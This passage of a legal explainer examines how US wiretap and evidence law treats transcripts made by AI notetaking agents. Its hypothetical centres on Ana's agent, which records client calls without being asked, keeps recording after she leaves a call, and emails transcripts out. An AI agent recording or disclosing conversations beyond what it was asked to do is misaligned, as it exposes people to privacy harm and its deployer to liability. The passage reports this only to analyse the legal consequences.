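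Madsen still admitted the recording, for two other reasons. She held that it was not a "conversation" because it contained mainly the sounds of a violent assault. She also held that Smith had impliedly consented to being recorded, because he knew his phone had voicemail and took the risk of triggering it. His consent alone was enough under Washington's exception for threats.

The first reason is hard to accept. As Justice Gordon McCloud pointed out in a separate opinion, Smith's threat was the most important evidence of his intent to kill, and it was plainly part of an exchange of words. She agreed with the result because of the exception for threats. Justice González thought the case was even simpler, because a man who records himself shouldn't be able to complain about it. He distinguished recordings made by a device that the defendant didn't know could record, and cited a brief that described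 the Amazon Echo case.

An hour-long meeting is a conversation under any of these opinions. The participants can't have consented to a recording they had no reason to expect, and most meetings contain no threats. So in Washington, a transcript that an agent makes without being asked would normally be inadmissible, even if the agent's deployer is innocent.

In *Bertha Huff v. Carol Spaw* (Judge Boggs, 2015), James Huff's phone dialed Carol Spaw from his pocket while he was traveling with his wife, Bertha. Spaw listened, realized that the call was an accident, and recorded part of what she heard. The Huffs sued her under the Wiretap Act. The Sixth Circuit held that James had no reasonable expectation of privacy, because he knew that phones sometimes dial by themselves and had done nothing to prevent it. The court compared him to a homeowner who leaves the windows uncovered, according to the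 Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Are You Free to Eavesdrop on Pocket Dials*. Bertha could continue her claim, because she hadn't made the call and wasn't responsible for her husband's phone.

*Huff* was a suit for damages, but it also affects what evidence is admissible, because section 2515 protects speech in a room only if the speaker could reasonably expect privacy. An owner who knows that his agent sometimes starts listening and leaves it running is in much the same position as James, who had no such expectation. His visitors are in the same position as Bertha, who did. A court might therefore have to exclude the visitors' side of a recorded conversation and admit the owner's, and what the jury heard could be very misleading.

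### Proving that a transcript is genuine

A party who offers a recording in federal court must first authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is. This is a low standard. Someone who was on the call can testify that the recording matches what they heard. If nobody can, Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the party describe the system that made the recording and show that it produces an accurate result. Under Rule 902(13), a written certificate from a qualified person can replace live testimony.

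Critics say that Rule 901(b)(9) confuses whether evidence is genuine with whether it is reliable. For example, a vendor's engineer can easily certify that a file is the transcript an agent's software produced on March 3, even if the transcript is full of mistakes. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay that examines federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026, reports a warning from a memo to the federal rules committee that repealing the rule could cause trouble for simple machine-generated evidence.

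Editing is another difficulty. Johnson's five-minute recording of Grayson became two clips when she sent it to herself, and about 26 seconds disappeared. She then deleted the original. An agent that trims silences or keeps only "key moments" similarly removes part of each recording.

Smith claimed late in his appeal that somebody had faked his voicemail, perhaps by synthesizing it digitally. The claim sounded far-fetched in 2017, and the court declined to consider it because his evidence, mainly a forensic expert's analysis, wasn't in the trial record. Anyone can now make such a fake cheaply. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a Rule 901(c) that the committee has drafted for this problem. A party who claims that a recording is an AI fake would have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to prove that the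 recording is more likely than not authentic.

The committee is keeping the draft in reserve because courts have seen few such disputes. Only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had faced one, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), but the number could be small because nobody noticed the fakes.

### Why machine output is usually not hearsay

Hearsay is a statement that a person made outside court, offered as evidence that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine that person. Software isn't a person, and Furman reports the committee's view that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, since the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

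Hearsay rules still apply to the human statements in an agent's transcript. If a client said "we shipped the faulty parts" and a customer sues the client, the statement is admissible against the client because it is the client's own. If the client said that a supplier shipped the faulty parts and the customer sues the supplier, the statement is ordinary hearsay, however accurately the agent transcribed it.

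An agent's summaries are harder to use as evidence. When a secretary writes "the client accepted the price", a lawyer can ask the secretary what the client's exact words were. An agent's summary contains the same kind of judgment, but nobody can be questioned about it. The hearsay rule therefore gives the least protection in the cases where people would most want to question the author.

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

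Rule 702 requires an expert witness's opinions to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party could try to avoid those requirements by offering a program's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 is meant to close that gap and would apply the same requirements to the output.

The first draft was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Many people thought its phrase "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to cover only artificial intelligence and to require advance notice and, except in unusual circumstances, an expert. It then decided not to seek public comment on the new version, and in June its parent committee agreed to more study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that spring that any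 version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Even if it took effect, Rule 707 might not cover an ordinary transcript. It would apply only to output that would require an expert if a person testified to it instead, and a person who types up a recording isn't usually an expert witness. It would more clearly cover the output of software that identifies a speaker by voiceprint or rates a caller's mood. A summary falls somewhere between the two.

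The draft's explanatory note is still useful because judges can consider the same points under the existing rules. It suggests asking what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. A notetaker that deletes the audio after transcribing it does badly on all three.

### How accurate the transcripts are

Speech recognition software can get a word wrong, as a human typist can, but it can also invent whole sentences. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used transcription model, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcriptions contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions were harmful in some way, such as by adding violence. In one, the speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and the software added that he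 had killed people.

These tests used a 2023 version of the software, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. Invented text was also more common for speakers who paused for longer, so a rate measured on one group doesn't carry over to a brisk sales meeting. The kind of error matters most for courts, because an invented sentence reads as smoothly as the rest of the transcript and is harder to notice than a garbled word.

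In *Dixon v. Royal Live Oaks Academy of the Arts* (2024), a federal court in South Carolina refused to consider automatically generated transcripts because they contained "errors", according to Bloomberg Government.

Audio is much better evidence than a transcript or summary. A jury can hear whether "that's great" was sincere, and either side can have the recording transcribed again. A transcript loses the tone and may attribute a sentence to the wrong speaker. To produce a summary, the software also selects what to include and rephrases it. If it changes "we might be able to do June" to "agreed to deliver in June", the mistake can be found by checking the transcript, provided someone kept it.

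Federal rules reflect this preference by normally requiring a party who wants to prove a recording's contents to produce the original. The party may use other evidence if the original is gone, unless that party destroyed it in bad faith. Privacy is a reason to delete audio quickly, because deletion protects everyone on the call from leaks and curious employees. But deletion also removes the only means of showing that the transcript is wrong. For a meeting assistant that people have agreed to, keeping the audio for a few weeks seems a reasonable compromise, since it gives participants time to correct the notes.

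### Meeting notes in civil lawsuits

Most transcripts will reach a court through discovery, the stage of a civil lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents that the other requests, even if they aren't admissible as evidence. Corporate lawyers have begun ejecting AI notetakers from meetings for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026). An AI transcript preserves the jokes, offhand remarks and quickly corrected statements that human minutes leave out. Lawyers for employees who sue now routinely request such transcripts.

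A company in a lawsuit has to produce documents that it possesses or controls, and Bloomberg Government expects disputes over whether this includes notes held by a vendor. A company that can download a transcript from the vendor's website will find it hard to deny that it controls the transcript. If an agent records conversations without being asked, the company may tell the court in good faith that no recordings exist and later find many.

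The deployer also can't simply delete the recordings. Once someone reasonably expects a lawsuit, they must preserve relevant evidence, and a judge can penalize them for failing to take reasonable steps to do so. The smart-speaker cases suggest deleting unrequested recordings as soon as they are found, which is still good advice when no dispute is expected. If a client has already complained, the deployer should stop the recording, secure the existing files and ask a lawyer before deleting anything.

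Attorney-client privilege lets people refuse to disclose confidential communications with their lawyers about legal advice. They can lose this privilege by letting an outsider listen. PYMNTS warns that a third-party notetaker may count as an outsider. In December 2025, the New York City Bar Association issued a formal opinion on lawyers' use of AI to record and transcribe conversations with clients.

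Letting an agent record a legal conversation can endanger attorney-client privilege, but the risk is easy to exaggerate. Privilege survives the presence of secretaries and interpreters who help the lawyer, and lawyers routinely keep confidential files on other companies' servers. A transcription service that is contractually barred from using the conversation looks much like a secretary, but one that trains its models on the conversation looks more like an outsider. The terms that make a vendor an eavesdropper in California could therefore also endanger privilege. Who receives the transcript may matter more than which vendor produces it. An agent that emails notes of a legal discussion to everyone on the invitation, including a supplier who didn't attend, has disclosed them to an outsider. The client could argue that an unauthorized disclosure by software shouldn't waive privilege, and that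 argument is stronger if the client asks for the notes back immediately.

A related protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit. It could apply to a summary that a lawyer ordered for that purpose, but Bloomberg Government describes the protection as limited and dependent on the facts. Notes that an agent made routinely, and not for a lawsuit, are unlikely to qualify.

### Ana's transcript in court

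No official asked Ana's agent to contact the regulator, so the agent wasn't acting for the state. If the regulator uses the passage against a client who was speaking after Ana left the call, the client can ask the court to exclude it under section 2515. The client must show that somebody, most plausibly the vendor, unlawfully intercepted that part of the call. If nobody intended the recording, the court can admit the passage.

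If Ana sues one of her Californian clients over a bill, section 632(d) excludes any transcript of a call in which she recorded the client intentionally. To use a transcript, she would have to argue that the recording was unintentional, which is hard for any call after she first read a transcript. The client can use any of the transcripts to sue her for recording, and can demand them in discovery. Once she expects such a suit, she has to keep all 30.

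Anyone who relies on a transcript will also want the audio. If the vendor deleted it, Ana and her clients can testify about what they said while she was on the call. But she can't say whether the transcript is accurate for the minutes after she left.

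## Penalties, damages and the right to sue

Someone who proves that a recording was illegal can claim thousands of dollars without showing that it caused them any loss. An agent can join so many calls that the combined damages could bankrupt its deployer. But so far, most people who have filed claims in smart assistant settlements have been due less than $60 each.

### Criminal penalties

Intentional interception is a federal felony punishable by up to five years in prison, and the same maximum applies to illegally disclosing or using what was said. In California, a violation of section 632 is punishable by a fine of up to $2,500, imprisonment (up to a year in county jail or a term in state prison), or both. The maximum fine rises to $10,000 for someone with a prior eavesdropping conviction.

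For most deployers and vendors, a civil suit is a greater risk than prosecution. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge a deployer over a recording she never asked for, because they would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that she intended it. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) notes that California's attorney general has not yet focused on using CIPA against businesses' online activity.

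### What a court can award

Under the U.S. Code's *Sec. 2520*, a federal court may award the plaintiff's losses plus the violator's profits, or statutory damages if those are higher. Statutory damages are $10,000 or $100 for each day of violation, whichever is greater, so the daily rate matters only after 100 days. The $10,000 figure was $1,000 before 1986, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The court can also make the defendant pay the plaintiff's legal fees.

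Congress wrote that a court "may" award these damages, although it used "shall" for a few minor violations in the same section. Several appeals courts have concluded that a judge can decline to award any. In *Dorris v. Absher* (1999), the Sixth Circuit told judges to calculate the damages, treating $10,000 as the presumed minimum, and then decide whether to award any. A judge could use this discretion to spare a deployer who deleted a single unwanted transcript on the day she found it.

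The federal section also has a good-faith defense for reliance on things like a court warrant or a statutory authorization. It doesn't help a deployer who honestly thought her agent only scheduled meetings, though she can still argue that she lacked intent.

CIPA lets an injured person sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, whichever is greater (California Penal Code section 637.2). If a leaked transcript cost a client a $20,000 contract, the client could claim $60,000. A client who lost nothing could still claim $5,000. The California section doesn't contain the federal statute's phrase "may assess", so a defendant has less basis for asking a judge to award nothing.

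### Counting people or recordings

Ana's agent recorded 25 Californians once each. At $5,000 a person, the total is $125,000. The table shows how that total would change if the agent had recorded some of them twice that month.

| | California, counting people | California, counting recordings | Federal, if the court awards the full sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client recorded once | $125,000 | $125,000 | $250,000 |
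| Ten clients recorded twice | $125,000 | $175,000 | $250,000 |
| Every client recorded twice | $125,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

The federal column doesn't change because each client's award stays at $10,000 until the violations have lasted more than 100 days. Federal law lets Ana record calls she takes part in, so she could be liable under it only for the minutes recorded after she left one call. If three people were still talking, together they could claim at most $30,000 in statutory damages.

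The California figure depends on what counts as a "violation". The section in the California Penal Code (2015) set the amount at $5,000 and didn't mention violations. The legislature amended it in 2016, according to the code's history note, and it now reads "per violation". That wording makes it hard to argue that a client the agent recorded ten times can claim only once.

It leaves other questions open. A single call might violate both section 631 and section 632. An agent that loses its connection and rejoins may produce two files from one meeting. In the debate over website tracking, businesses have complained that they face $5,000 in damages for every page visit. For an agent, the most sensible way to count violations is one per conversation for each person recorded, because section 632 protects a "confidential communication", not a file. Damages would then double if the agent recorded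 a second meeting, but not if it rejoined the first after losing its connection.

Whether damages are counted per recording or per person recorded matters more when an AI agent makes the recordings than when a human does. A human who secretly tapes calls has to decide to do it and usually has to be present, which limits the number of recordings. If a company runs 200 agents that each join five calls a day, with one Californian on each call, its exposure grows by $5 million every working day under the per-recording count, but stops growing under the per-person count once the agents have recorded every client.

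The Constitution may limit such totals. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury found that a company made about 1.85 million illegal automated calls, which came to $925 million at $500 a call. The Ninth Circuit held that total statutory damages can be so disproportionate that they violate due process, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether these did. The ruling doesn't set a maximum, and it would be of little help to a small business facing a total of $125,000.

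### Proving a real injury in federal court

Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury. A right to statutory damages isn't enough by itself.

In *Thele v. Google*, two users allege that Google switched on its AI model, Gemini, by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. In July 2026, Judge Noel Wise ruled that they had failed to show that Gemini had harmed them, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). They alleged that Gemini could reach sensitive information but didn't identify any that it had accessed, Bleicher and Landis report. They also lacked standing to seek an injunction because they could turn the features off themselves. They have since amended their complaint.

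Inside Class Actions concludes that plaintiffs must allege what an AI tool did, not what it could do. This limits the value of California's capability test, because under *Thele* a vendor's ability to use a conversation is not enough for a plaintiff to sue in federal court.

Plaintiffs did better in two cases about recorded conversations. In the Otter case, Judge Lee accepted the alleged recordings as a sufficient injury. In *Lisota*, Judge Jenkins ruled on the merits, which she could do only if the patient had standing. These rulings conflict with *Thele* less than they seem to, because the plaintiffs in Otter and *Lisota* alleged that software had captured particular conversations.

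A person named in an agent's transcript is in the same position, but recording a mundane conversation may still create liability. Inside Class Actions' *Another Court Dismisses Website Privacy Suit for Lack of Article III Standing* (2026) describes a growing line of cases following the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Popa v. Microsoft*. In April 2026 a judge applied that decision to dismiss a suit over a news website that collected visitors' IP addresses, locations and browser types. A defendant could argue that recording two people choosing a meeting time is just as harmless. California's Supreme Court protected that kind of call in *Flanagan*, so the claim might fail in federal court but succeed in state court.

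Bleicher and Landis think the woman suing SoundHound over her Chipotle order left out a federal claim to improve her chances of staying in state court, where standing rules can be less strict.

### Washington's injury requirement

Washington's statute is the easiest to violate by accident but harder to sue under, because the plaintiff must show an injury to "his or her business, his or her person, or his or her reputation". Statutory damages are $100 a day, up to $1,000.

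Car owners ran into this requirement when they sued Honda, Toyota, Volkswagen, General Motors and Ford. The owners suing Honda alleged that its cars' entertainment systems copied every text message from any phone connected to them. The owners couldn't retrieve the copies, but the police could. In November 2023, a federal appeals court refused to revive four of the suits, having already rejected the one against Ford. The court ruled that the owners hadn't shown the kind of injury the statute requires. That isn't the same as permitting the recording, so the headline of the report by Smalley (2023), *Court rules automakers can record and intercept owner text messages*, goes too far.

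A Washington court may exclude an agent's unrequested transcript from a trial even though nobody meant to make it, but the people recorded get no money unless it harmed them. Annoyance alone probably wouldn't meet that requirement, but losing business because the agent emailed the transcript to a competitor could.

### Class actions and individual claims

Few people will hire a lawyer over $5,000, so large recording cases usually depend on a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A judge must first certify the class, and one obstacle to certification is working out what each member is owed.

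That obstacle decided part of *Garner v. Amazon* in July 2025. According to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025), the judge certified a class under Washington's consumer protection law. An Echo doesn't keep a list of who is speaking, and the people who hadn't registered a device had no method for counting the unauthorized recordings of each person. For that reason, the judge refused to let them seek damages as a class under state wiretap laws.

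A class of people recorded by a meeting agent could usually count its members' recordings fairly easily. Vendors contesting the class would have to rely on other differences between members, such as whether each conversation was confidential and whether each person had seen a notice.

In the Google Assistant case, Judge Freeman certified only a class of people who had bought Google devices, and only for contract and unfair-competition claims. She declined to certify a class of people the Assistant had recorded after a false activation. Google and Apple both settled before trial. A judge gave Apple's Siri settlement final approval in September 2025 (Mealey's, 2025, *$95 Million Settlement Of Siri Eavesdropping Class Action Gets Final Approval*). The settlement allowed up to $20 per device for at most five devices, according to Courthouse News, but claimants received much less.

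The other Siri figures below come from *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* (2026) by OpenClassActions, a website that promotes class-action claims. The Google payment figures come from Rijo (2026), *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, and the Google class sizes come from Heise's *How revealing is Google Assistant?*.

| | Apple's Siri | Google Assistant |
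|---|---|---|
| Total | $95 million | $68 million |
| People eligible | About 85.2 million | 60 million device buyers and 266 million others, by the plaintiffs' estimate |
| People who claimed | About 2.19 million | About 1.49 million |
| Payment | About $8 a device | About $18 to $56 for each buyer, which is roughly $18 a device for up to three devices, and $2 to $10 for each person in the privacy group |
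| Progress | Paid in January 2026 | Final approval on October 13, 2026 |

If each of the 1.49 million claimants in the Google case had won $5,000, the total would have been $7.45 billion, more than a hundred times the settlement. The settlement is a poor measure of what the recordings were worth, because many claimants might not have been able to prove that Google recorded them, and the people with privacy claims had no certified class to strengthen their bargaining position. The lawyers received about $22.7 million of the settlement fund, and the four people who led the case received $5,000 each.

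The law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow sent a letter withdrawing 69,507 Google users from the certified class so that each could bring a separate claim in arbitration, a private hearing without a judge or jury, instead of waiting for a settlement. Google objected that a mass withdrawal violated these users' rights and that they hadn't signed individual requests. Judge Freeman allowed the withdrawal in February 2025 because each person had authorized the firm to act, according to DLA Piper's *Google unable to avoid mass opt-out in privacy class action* (2025). Judges in privacy cases against 23andMe and TikTok had required individual requests.

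At $5,000 each, 69,507 claims would come to about $348 million, five times the class settlement. Not all of these people would have had a claim under CIPA, but the potential liability gives a company reason to settle. Google had itself tried to send users' claims to arbitration in 2023. The court found that it had waited too long, according to Law360's *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation*. A vendor whose terms require arbitration may likewise face thousands of arbitration claims from account holders. People without accounts haven't agreed to those terms, so they can go to court.

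### The campaign to rewrite CIPA

In October 2025, Judge Chhabria ruled that Meta hadn't read a patient's messages in transit. He also called CIPA "a total mess" and urged California's legislature to start again. According to Mondaq, he interpreted the statute narrowly in part because its civil penalties are punitive. This argument for reading the law in a defendant's favor gets stronger as the sum per violation increases.

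The legislature was already considering Senate Bill 690. The version the state senate passed in 2025 would have exempted anything done for a "commercial business purpose" from CIPA's rules on wiretapping, recording and pen registers. A pen register logs details such as the numbers a telephone dials, but not the contents of the calls. Plaintiffs had been using the pen register rule to sue over website software that collects visitors' internet addresses.

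The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026) summarizes the arguments for and against the bill. The bill's sponsor, a business coalition, said that lawsuits had grown from about 600 to 4,000 in 18 months, with settlement demands of $20,000 to $5 billion. It said one lawyer had targeted about 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento on behalf of a single plaintiff, also a lawyer, who had never been their customer. The coalition also cited an analysis of 64 health-care class actions in which lawyers' fees averaged over $2 million and class members received an average of $17.67.

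Opponents answered that the exemption would let companies listen through televisions and baby monitors to train AI. The coalition wanted California's main consumer privacy law to govern online business instead, but that law relies on people opting out and gives them no right to sue over such violations. Law Firm Alliance's *SB 690 Moves Forward Amid Surge in California CIPA Website Tracking Lawsuits* reports the objection that a company might have been able to secretly record conversations by changing a Zoom setting, as long as it could name a business purpose.

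The coalition had a good argument about internet addresses, but its remedy was far too broad. Taking notes for a client meeting is plainly a business purpose, so the original bill could have protected both Ana and her vendor, no matter how private the calls were. The committee also noted that section 632 suits over online activity were fairly rare and could involve serious intrusions. In one, a jury found Meta liable for secretly collecting reproductive-health information from users of the Flo app.

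The bill's author agreed to narrow it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. From January 1, 2027, private plaintiffs can no longer bring pen-register claims against private companies over websites and apps, though the attorney general still can. The change also applies to pending claims in suits from the previous two years. Ortiz (2026) reports in *How Silicon Valley used Main Street’s outrage against California privacy law* that the change shields large technology companies as well as the small businesses that campaigned for it.

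The new law does not affect claims over recorded conversations, and it may encourage more of them. Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026) report in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* that plaintiffs' lawyers are already turning to section 631 and the federal Wiretap Act. Newsom has asked the legislature to revisit the rest of CIPA. A modest change for AI agents would be to count one violation per person per conversation and let judges award no damages, as federal law does. That would protect a deployer who quickly corrected a mistake without excusing a vendor that built its business on secret recordings.

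### What Ana might owe

Ana's likely maximum under California law is a little below $125,000. If her first call was with a Californian and she read the transcript that day, she can argue that she didn't intend that recording, which would reduce the maximum to $120,000. Each client would also have to show that the call was confidential or that the agent's transcription violated section 631. The 25 clients are few enough to sue together without a class action, and the transcripts prove what the agent recorded. Clients generally have one year to sue under CIPA and two under the Wiretap Act from the time they could reasonably have discovered the recording, so those who received the emailed transcript can't wait long. They may prefer to sue the vendor, which is more likely to be able to pay.
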